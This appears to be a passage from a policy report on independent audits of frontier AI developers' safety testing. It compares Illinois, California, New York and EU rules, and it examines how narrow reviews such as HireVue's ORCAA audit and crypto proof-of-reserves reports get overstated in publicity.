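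Every year, the company must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the law. That section covers the framework, the reports the company publishes with each new model, and the summaries it sends the state about risks from models it uses internally. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find the company compliant with Section 10 even if the company had reported an incident late or punished an employee for speaking up.

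The law directly addresses only some of the eight stages of the biology test. It requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and how it reviews the results before deciding to release a model. The law doesn't mention elicitation or scoring, so the auditor would check them mainly against the company's commitments in the framework. The auditor can look for the run logs if the company has committed to testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests, but has little to check if the framework contains only a general promise to test for biological risk.

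The audit must cover more than the framework's design, because the company must also implement the framework and comply with it. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. But the law doesn't specify what period the audit must cover. Unless the report states the period, as a SOC Type 2 report does, a reader can't tell whether the auditor examined twelve months of testing or only the two weeks before the visit.

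#### What does "substantially complied" mean?

The auditor's report must describe whether the company "substantially complied" with Section 10 and explain any material deviations. The Illinois General Assembly did not define substantial compliance, but it required auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. This suggests reasonable assurance, the level an ordinary financial audit provides. However, those standards were not written for AI frameworks, and the law does not explicitly tie them to reasonable assurance.

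Suppose the developer in the biology example claims that it followed its framework. One auditor reads 59 runs, compares the model versions with server records and interviews the markers. Another reads the framework and 15 transcripts. Both could report substantial compliance. Each report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so readers could find out about the difference, but only if they read past the conclusion.

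The law gives auditors much better access than most reviewers have had. They are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may require them to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions could make it hard for an auditor to show later what a conclusion was based on. The law refers only to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews, but an auditor would find it hard to judge from documents alone whether a safety manager really has the power to stop a release.

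#### Publication and penalties

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. It has no right to block the report simply because it dislikes the conclusion. By contrast, under the OpenAI contract terms published in 2025, an assessor needed OpenAI's written approval to publish.

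The redactions also limit what the state sees. The company sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, and the provision that lets them request access also allows redactions. If the most important evidence is a trade secret, even the officials who enforce the law may have to rely on the auditor's description of it.

A company that fails to arrange an audit, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single audit at AAL-2 costs at least about that much. Paying the first fine could therefore be cheaper than a thorough audit, so the published report probably gives a company a stronger reason to comply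 than the fine does.

The law also lets the state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a company can follow instead, but only if the federal document requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. A voluntary agreement such as the White House accord is unlikely to qualify, because it does not require anything.

### California: rules for auditors

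California approved AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Neither requires a company to have such an audit, and the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states this explicitly.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may offer or conduct such audits from 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An outsider who examines whether a developer followed that framework would therefore probably need to register. Someone who only tests what a model can do probably would not, because a capability test is not an audit of controls.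 Someone who reviews a developer's evaluation process might need to register, depending on whether the developer relies on those evaluations to comply with the law.

A registered auditor's report must set out the scope and results, the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. In the biology example, an auditor who asked for the logs of abandoned runs but never received them would have to report that.

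This is the most useful reporting rule in any of the American texts, but under AB 1405 the report goes to the company, which doesn't have to publish it. Illinois audits become public, but the auditor has to describe only the information reviewed and has no separate duty to list what was missing. A single audit that met both states' requirements would give the public a much better report than either law guarantees.

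Combining the two could be awkward because California auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, while an Illinois developer may forbid an auditor from copying or removing materials. The developer could solve this by keeping an archive for the auditor, but the auditor would then depend on the developer to preserve the evidence.

#### Who counts as independent?

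The two states also define independence differently. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. CalMatters' text of AB 1405 also bars the auditor from assigning anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. People working on the audit may not negotiate for a job with the company while it is under way. The auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.

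The last of these rules could affect the specialist organisations that currently do most of this work. If METR later audited OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, someone would have to decide whether its earlier recommendations counted as designing the tests. They seem well short of that, but the rule would clearly bar a biosecurity group that had written the 200 questions in the biology example. Because so few organisations are qualified, developers may have to choose between getting advice from an evaluator and having it audit their tests.

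Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting if their report covers the subjects the law requires. Those who do must comply with the AICPA's attestation standards, which don't bind specialist AI evaluators. Under the same California law, an accountant's report could therefore state a level of assurance while a specialist evaluator's report gives results without one.

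#### Designated expert auditors

SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria for choosing these organisations, with advice from engineers at competing AI companies, safety experts and others. An organisation must show expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measurements that assessment depends on. This expertise is much closer to the skill needed to judge the biology questions than anything in the rules for compliance audits.

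An earlier version of the bill would have given certified developers stronger legal protection, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

That change makes sense because a presumption of reasonable care would have made certification very valuable to developers before anyone had agreed on what a certifier should check. It would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can ask what the auditor examined and weigh the audit accordingly.

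### New York: an audit requirement that disappeared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required third-party audits when legislators introduced it. The final version dropped that requirement and replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's frontier AI law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

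Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law covers transparency, reporting and disclosure by large developers, and it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A developer can still invite a reviewer, but the law leaves the scope, criteria and publication of the review to the developer and reviewer.

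### Compliance or adequacy?

The Illinois audit is what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with the law and with the company's own framework. The law requires the framework to describe how the company sets thresholds, but it doesn't prescribe the thresholds themselves.

Auditing developers against their own frameworks can penalize the one that promised more. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and both models score 46% on the biology test. The first developer has promised extra safeguards at 40% and finishes them a week after release. The second has set its threshold at 70% and adds no safeguards. The first has broken its framework, so its auditor may report a material deviation and it could face a fine, while the second has complied fully. Someone who compared the two audit reports would probably trust the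 second developer more, even though only the first added safeguards.

The second developer could even have started with a 40% threshold and raised it to 70% before testing. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The auditor could check that it had done so, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the justification was good. The audit report's recommendations also concern how the company can improve its compliance.

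An adequacy reviewer would instead ask whether a model that scores 46% or 69% could help an untrained person make a weapon, and might judge the second developer much more harshly than the first.

A legislature has good reasons to start with compliance, which auditors can judge more consistently than adequacy. A law that required an opinion on adequacy would let a private firm that the developer chooses and pays decide what is adequate. If the auditor's standard were too low, the developer could also cite the opinion in its defence.

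The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version of SB 813 under which a state commission would have written two sets of standards. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and "advanced safety" standards would have covered systems that go substantially beyond it. The final law includes neither the commission nor the advanced standards. Those standards would have helped auditors judge adequacy, because they would have come from a public body and applied to every developer.

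A legislature could also narrow the gap without asking auditors to decide how much risk is acceptable. It could require developers to specify the tests, the pass marks and the amount of elicitation in advance in every framework, and to explain why a model below the pass mark would be safe. Auditors would still check compliance, but the commitments would be specific enough for them to tell whether a developer had broken one, and outside experts could debate the pass marks in public.

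Section 10 may already lead Illinois auditors to assess whether evaluations are adequate, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the audit covers compliance with the whole section. If a developer publishes a claim that its model would not help an untrained person much, the auditor arguably has to consider whether that claim is misleading. The prohibition does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would not have to prove the claim true. But to decide whether it was reasonable, the auditor would have to look at the questions, the elicitation and the inference drawn from the 46% figure. Until someone tests this provision, auditors will probably differ on how far they have to go.

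### The EU's code for AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", or risk of large-scale harm across society.

Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. Outside testing is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches in good time and finds nobody qualified. The outside evaluators run their own tests and do not have to examine the developer's. The code therefore mainly provides for what the Frontier Model Forum calls robustness work, rather than a review of the evaluation process.

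The code requires signatories to assess separately, at least once a year, whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They can make this assessment themselves, and they submit it to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office gets more information than the public, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

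### What platform audits can teach

The EU demands much more of auditors under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's rules require the auditor to reach conclusions with reasonable assurance, a level that none of the AI texts in the table requires.

Some of the platforms' duties resemble those of an AI developer. A platform must assess the systemic risks its service creates, such as harm to minors or to elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. An auditor who checks compliance with that duty has to judge whether the measures are adequate, because a platform with ineffective measures has broken the law. In Illinois, by contrast, the question of adequacy depends mostly on what the company has promised.

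Auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If they cannot audit something or reach an opinion on it, they must explain why. In some of the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating. They still gave conclusions on other duties, so readers could see which parts of a platform's conduct the audit supported.

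An AI auditor could do the same, giving a positive conclusion on whether staff followed the biology test plan and no conclusion on whether the 46% result shows that the model is safe. That would be more honest than a single finding of substantial compliance, but it might frustrate readers because the missing conclusions could be the ones they cared about most, as they were for anyone who wanted to know about the duties under investigation.

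If a law requires reasonable assurance, the auditor must say so when the evidence or criteria are not good enough to give it, but the requirement doesn't create those criteria. Illinois doesn't require a level of assurance, so an auditor there in the same position could do less work and still report substantial compliance.

### Promises outside the law

Company pledges are weaker on most of the five points, mainly because the company can decide each of them later. Altman promised "employee-like access" without specifying what outside evaluators would review or by what criteria, and the November agreements set a different scope of review for each assessor. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that a voluntary arrangement can go deeper than a legal minimum, but METR could not have demanded that access and has no right to it again.

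The White House accord has the same weakness. It is voluntary, so an assessor who loses access cannot use it to get that access back.

From 2028, some of these promises could become binding in Illinois. If a large developer writes into its framework that an outside organisation will review its biology tests before every major release, it must keep that promise. The auditor will check each year whether it has, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a breach. The same promise in a speech or blog post would be much harder to enforce. The ban on misleading statements might apply, but a company that meant what it said and later changed its mind could argue that it acted in good faith.

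The Illinois General Assembly requires a developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but does not require any particular use of them. The non-committal sentence about outside experts in Anthropic's 2025 policy might well satisfy that requirement. A competitor that promised a full outside review before each release would take on a legal risk that Anthropic's wording avoids, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

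## Can a limited review be mistaken for an endorsement?

A developer that arranges an outside review will usually announce it, and more people will read the announcement than the review. Those readers may mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole company, even if nobody lied.

Suppose a reviewer randomly picks 15 of the 200 answers in a developer's biology test, checks their marks against the answer key, and writes, "We checked 15 answers from the March test and found no marking errors." The developer's safety team summarises this as "reviewers found no marking errors in the biology test". A press officer shortens it to "outside experts found no problems with our biology testing". A journalist who respects the reviewer then reports that the reviewer has cleared the company's safety work. In September, a customer asks whether a newer model is safe, and a salesperson sends them the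 article.

When the safety team left out the number 15, it also left out the scope of the review. Reviewers often state their finding and the limits of their work separately, so anyone who shortens the text can keep the finding and omit the limits.

The press officer's readers will probably take "found no problems" to mean there were none. But if 10 of 200 answers were marked wrongly, a reviewer who read 15 at random would miss all ten errors about 45% of the time, and ten errors could be enough to put the model over the threshold.

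The journalist treated the reviewer's reputation as evidence about work the reviewer had never seen. Readers who know a reviewer is careful may assume it would have objected to anything seriously wrong at the company.

The salesperson applied an old finding to a new model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

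### Do readers notice the level of assurance?

Accounting researchers have tested whether people understand the difference between limited and reasonable assurance, often using companies' sustainability reports. Companies can buy either level of assurance for these reports, and most that buy assurance choose limited.

*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 117 MBA students, who stood in for private investors, with 110 auditors who averaged 8.7 years' experience. Everyone read about a fictional electronics company's water use, along with an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance. They then rated their confidence in the information on a scale from 1 to 11.

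| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The students and auditors had similar confidence in the information under reasonable assurance. Under limited assurance both groups were less confident, but the students' confidence fell only about half as much, so they trusted the information more than the auditors thought it deserved.

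The students had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue, and anyone who got one wrong received feedback and tried again. People who skim a press release get no such help, so they may well misunderstand it more. However, the gap of 0.69 points is modest, and the difference between the groups' reactions was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042, on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction). Bhaskar and colleagues also use the auditors' ratings as a benchmark but don't claim that those ratings are correct.

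In *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) tested 436 private investors in the United States. When one report covered both the financial and the sustainability information, the level of assurance made no difference to the investors' judgments. When the reports were separate, investors found the sustainability information more credible with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance, the higher level, and were more willing to invest.

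*User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (Sheldon, 2016) found that private investors considered a company's greenhouse gas figures equally credible with limited or reasonable assurance. However, they thought management's report as a whole was more reliable with limited assurance if the company's emissions were better than the industry average, and with reasonable assurance if they were worse. Sheldon suggests that the wording of limited assurance reports may be partly responsible, because it makes clear that management could have sought more assurance.

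Sheldon also tested reports that gave reasonable assurance on some figures and limited assurance on others. Investors generally found these about as reliable as reports with a single level of assurance. Giving each claim about the biology test its own level is still the accurate way to report, but readers may form one overall impression.

There is better evidence for explaining the assurance levels than for naming them. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, studied sentences that compare the amount of evidence and assurance in one kind of engagement with the other. Without these sentences, readers could not tell the two kinds of report apart. When only the limited assurance report included them, as the rules then required, only better-informed readers could tell the reports apart. Less informed readers could also do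 so when both reports included them.

The studies disagree about whether private investors trust limited assurance less, equally or more. Their participants judged companies' sustainability data, and regulators or AI customers might read a review of an evaluation process differently. But if people struggle with the standard labels in accountants' fixed-form reports, there is little reason to expect them to understand a reviewer's own terms without help.

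### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that employers use to assess job candidates. In April and May 2020, the consultancy ORCAA audited the company's pre-built assessments for early-career hiring. The assessments score candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability, using recorded interviews and games. In the use that ORCAA examined, employers then interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked, and had a person review the rest.

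ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff and outsiders, including groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, about how the assessments could fail. It then discussed with HireVue which concerns were most pressing and how to address them. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concludes that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also states on its first page that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms".

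HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a press release on 12 January. The release and the report differ in several ways.

| Subject | ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments covered | Pre-built assessments for early-career hiring, and no custom ones | Quotes the conclusion as being about "[HireVue] assessments" |
| Choice of example | "Not necessarily common or representative"; ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one | "A representative use case" |
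| Accuracy of the scores | Considered only as it relates to fairness and bias | Not mentioned |
| Planned and completed fixes | ORCAA accepted HireVue's word and did not check them | Not mentioned |

HireVue broadened ORCAA's conclusion by changing one word. ORCAA had written "the assessments", meaning the pre-built ones it had audited, and HireVue replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article for human resources professionals, then reported, without the brackets, that "HireVue's assessments" worked as advertised.

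HireVue mentioned the early-career assessment in the next sentence of its release and linked to the full report, so a careful reader could have found the limits. It might also argue that a challenging example is a harder test than a representative one. That would be a reasonable defence of ORCAA's method, but HireVue told its readers that the example was representative, which ORCAA had not said.

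The release also came about eight months after the audit, and HireVue had changed its assessments in the meantime. For example, it had started scoring very short answers by algorithm instead of sending them to a human reviewer, and it had upgraded the parts of its models that analyse language. These changes may have been improvements, but ORCAA had not checked how HireVue carried them out, so the audit was weaker evidence about the assessments candidates were taking in January 2021.

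ORCAA made the misreading easier by putting its most favourable finding in a bullet point that makes sense on its own, without repeating the limits there. It ended by citing HireVue's decision to seek an audit and act on the findings as evidence that the company cares about fairness. An audit of one product can't establish whether that is true, and a reader could take the statement as approval of the whole company.

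Three months later, HireVue (2021) published the result of another audit, by Landers Workforce Science, of how the company applies occupational psychology. The auditors concluded that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards and that the audit "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". The headline was that the audit "affirms the scientific foundation" of the assessments. The conclusion about industry standards partly supports this headline. However, an approach with no critical weaknesses could still have serious ones, a possibility that "affirms" excludes.

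In *Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's blog, Zuloaga (2021) wrote that the company planned more audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions". HireVue thus led readers to expect favorable results before anyone knew them, though it may not have meant to influence the audits.

### Proof of reserves

In HireVue's case, readers could have corrected their impression by reading the full report. But some reviews are so narrow that readers would not find what they want to know even in the full report.

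After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers of other exchanges wanted to know whether their money was safe. Several exchanges hired outside firms to produce "proof of reserves" reports, which confirm that an exchange holds certain assets at a particular moment. The investor office of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned in its *Investor Advisory* (2023) that such reports "do not provide any meaningful assurance". The firms that prepare them probably don't check what the exchange owes, or whether it borrowed the assets just for the report.

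Suppose an exchange owes its customers $120 million but has only $80 million in bitcoin. On Monday it borrows another $40 million. On Tuesday a reviewer confirms that it holds $120 million, and on Wednesday it repays the loan. The reviewer's figure is correct, but the exchange still cannot pay all its customers.

A check of the assets also provides no evidence about the exchange's governance or internal controls. If the firm performed agreed-upon procedures, the exchange's management decided what the firm would check. Management can also decide whether to publish the results and in how much detail.

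Exchanges nevertheless used such reports to reassure the public. CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector's Reserve Reports Can't Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023) cites Kraken, which reported holding $19 billion in bitcoin and ether, and Crypto.com, which published data showing that it fully backed its clients' assets. The PCAOB's staff were concerned about what customers would infer from such figures. They named no exchange and did not claim that any of the figures was false.

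Even Accounting Today, a trade publication, used misleading language when it reported the regulator's warning. It listed companies that had publicised "such audits", although the regulator's point was that these reports are not audits. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, has similarly cautioned investors about narrow services with names like "Valuation Audit" and about businesses that boast of "successful" audits.

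### How OpenAI described the gpt-oss review

The outside review of OpenAI's worst-case tests for gpt-oss is more encouraging, because readers can compare OpenAI's account with METR's, which lists the questions METR was not asked to judge.

OpenAI's description of its review is much better than HireVue's. OpenAI called the work a review of methodology, which gives readers some idea of the scope, and disclosed that it had turned down half of the advice.

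OpenAI's figures could still mislead people who see nothing else. OpenAI counts 9 of 12 urgent recommendations as adopted, and a reader might take this as a 75% score for the model's safety, when it measures only how much of the advice OpenAI took. A journalist who repeated the figure would leave readers unaware that OpenAI had not shared its High thresholds with METR. METR's separate account protects against this, but only for people who look for it.

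### Should reviewers refuse narrow engagements?

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to appear more trustworthy than it is. HireVue drew this criticism for its use of the ORCAA audit. In *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), The Markup asked whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are "simply good PR". Alex Engler criticised HireVue in Fast Company, and Low (2021), who reposted his article, described the company as more interested in favourable press than in honest self-examination.

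Critics argue that reviewers should refuse narrow work because the developer gets most of the benefit as soon as it can name the reviewer. The developer can then publicise the good findings, while the reviewer has little control over how people understand them. A narrow review may also replace a fuller one, because a company that can say "we have been audited" is under less pressure to allow more access. On this view, reviewers have only their names to bargain with and should not lend them to a company that will let them see very little. Bhaskar and colleagues quote a similar complaint from the environmental group Ceres, which says limited assurance on sustainability reports "may convey a false sense of comfort".

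Narrow reviews have helped to fix problems. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of interview videos for human scoring because they had too little content. Analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue then began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. That doesn't prove the new scores are fair, but perhaps nobody would have looked into the difference without the audit. OpenAI also changed its gpt-oss tests after hearing from reviewers. Narrow reviews also give a young profession practice, and a company that has had a good experience may agree to a wider review next time. ORCAA notes that most companies commission no independent audit of their algorithms.

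Developers add that a review should fit its purpose. A team unsure about the marking key for its biology test needs a biologist for a week, and a six-month audit of the company would not answer its question any better. If critics treat every published narrow review as deceptive, developers have a reason to keep such reviews private or stop commissioning them, and the public would know even less.

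The reviewers and developers are right that narrow reviews can be valuable, but their best arguments are about advice, while the critics are mainly worried about publicity. A biologist can privately improve a marking key without misleading anyone, and the developer benefits from the advice even if it never publicizes the review. A reviewer can therefore accept narrow work and still set conditions on how the developer advertises it.

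It makes sense for a reviewer to refuse the work when the finding would be of little use even to a reader who understood all its limits. Proof of reserves without a check of debts is close to such a case, because customers want to know whether the exchange can pay them, and reserves alone don't show that. A review of the biology test's design would be more useful, because a better-designed test is useful whatever else the developer does.

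Individual refusals also have limited effect if someone else will take the job. According to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies*, the accounting firm Mazars paused work for all its cryptocurrency clients within weeks of being hired by Binance. But the PCAOB's staff note that firms outside the accounting profession also produce proof-of-reserve reports. Most AI evaluators are outside the profession too, and no professional body could stop a developer from replacing a reviewer who refuses.

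### What existing reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of the context readers need to interpret an AI evaluation. The proposal is based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. An audit card covers six features, and its writers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

To see how much of this evaluators already disclose, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to early 2025. They gave each report a score for each feature: 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

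| Feature | What readers should learn | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Evaluation scope | What they tested and why, and when the findings will be out of date | 1.25 |
| Methodology | How they ran the evaluation and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Their access to the model, time, computing and funding | 0.35 |
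| Process integrity | Who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review mechanisms | Who checked the work, and how outsiders can correct it | 1.10 |

Most reports gave at least some account of what the evaluators had done, but far fewer described the conditions of the work. Only 7 of the 20 specified the resources available to the evaluators, and only 3 gave details of how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even those 3 mostly described the people hired to provide human scores for comparison, not the main evaluation team. None of the 20 stated what would make its findings obsolete.

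These omissions make several of the misreadings more likely. A reader who doesn't know that an evaluator had four days may assume it had enough time to find any serious problem. If the report doesn't say when its findings stop applying, a salesperson can send it out a year later without going against anything in it.

The scores don't reflect the quality of external reviews alone, because the sample also includes developers' reports on their own models. Staufer and colleagues assessed only how thoroughly authors reported their work, so a report could earn full marks for review mechanisms by stating that nobody had reviewed it. The reports also predate the longer reviews of 2026, some of which disclosed much more.

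An audit card takes time to complete, which is a real burden for a small team with a week to test a model. Readers also need a way to check that the card is accurate, and, like any other page, it can be left out of a press release. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, so the most important limits have to appear in the conclusion itself.

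### Which remedies would work?

A reviewer should put the main limit in the same sentence as the favourable finding, because a separate *statement of exclusions* may not be enough. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which covers an audit of a hiring tool for a New York City law, has a separate section on what was out of scope. Its table of contents lists the opinion on page 3 and the exclusions on page 6, so someone who stops after the opinion may miss them. ORCAA listed its exclusions before its findings, and HireVue still called the example representative. ORCAA could have written: "In the one early-career use we examined, the pre-built assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias." HireVue would then have had to cut or alter the sentence to make it broader.

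A *stated level of assurance* helps specialists and makes it harder for the reviewer to be vague. The experiments suggest that it helps other readers less and might backfire. Low and Boo's results support adding a plain comparison, such as "We read documents and did not check any test results. A fuller review would have compared a sample of the results with the plan." Fuller reviews should include the comparison too, since Low and Boo found that readers distinguished the levels best when both kinds of report had it.

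*Conditions under which the conclusion lapses* address the problem of outdated findings, and they should fit the claim. A conclusion that the marking key is correct can still hold after a new model is released, but a conclusion about the 46% score should lapse because the score belongs to one model. The developer will usually know about a change before the reviewer does, so the contract should require it to tell the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues also propose new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of parts that change quickly. An old article about the review may stay online, but a lapse date gives a customer who finds the report a reason to ask for something newer.

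*Control over how the developer uses the reviewer's name* addresses the press release directly. A contract could include a clause like this:

> The developer may refer to this review publicly only by quoting the reviewer's conclusion in full or by using words the reviewer has approved in writing.

The clause should cover every public reference to the review, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by writing "independent experts" instead of naming the reviewer. It reverses the usual arrangement, in which the developer approves what the reviewer publishes. A developer that cannot wait a week for approval, such as when a journalist calls, can quote the whole conclusion instead, provided the conclusion is short.

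The reviewer needs a *right to correct misuse* because the clause will sometimes fail. Under terms like those OpenAI published in 2025, a reviewer might have to ask the developer for permission to contradict it. The contract should instead let the reviewer publish its conclusion and a correction immediately whenever someone misdescribes the review.

Reviewers may hesitate to use this right against a company whose models they hope to test again. They can make a public dispute less likely by publishing their conclusion on their own website on the day of the announcement. ORCAA did not do this. Its website notice, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to HireVue to download the report. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would oversee AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Such a body could require all auditors to insist on the same terms, so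 that a developer could not choose an auditor that asked for less.

The contract binds only the developer and the reviewer, so journalists, investors and customers can still describe the review however they like. The wording of the conclusion matters most for them, because it is what they will read if they check.

### A model conclusion, and a press release

A reviewer who has examined only the design of the biology test could write this:

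> Between 2 and 13 March 2026, we reviewed the written design of the developer's biology test. We read the test plan of 1 March, all 200 questions and the marking key, and judged them against criteria we had fixed beforehand. If staff follow the plan, we expect its marking procedure to give accurate scores, except that it has no rule for refusals. We have seen none of the model's answers, and we have no opinion on whether a low score means a model is safe. Our review of the design gives no assurance about how staff ran the test. A fuller review would have checked a sample of the answers and run records. Our conclusion lapses on 1 September 2026, or earlier if the developer changes the questions, the key or the marking procedure.

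A developer that wanted good publicity might announce it as follows:

> Independent experts have validated our biology testing. After studying all 200 questions, they concluded that our marking procedure gives accurate scores. Our new model scored 46%, below the level at which we would add extra safeguards.

The reviewer did study all 200 questions, and the model did score 46%. But "validated" is false, because the reviewer did not assess whether the test measures the danger. The middle sentence mentions neither the condition that staff follow the plan nor the missing rule for refusals. The score is true, but it is the most misleading part, because the developer puts it straight after the experts' approval and so suggests that the experts checked it.

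One sentence in the model conclusion prevents this reading: "We have seen none of the model's answers, and we have no opinion on whether a low score means that a model is safe." A journalist who finds it can see that the experts did not confirm the 46%. If the contract requires the developer to print the conclusion in full, the sentence will appear in the press release, a few lines from the score.
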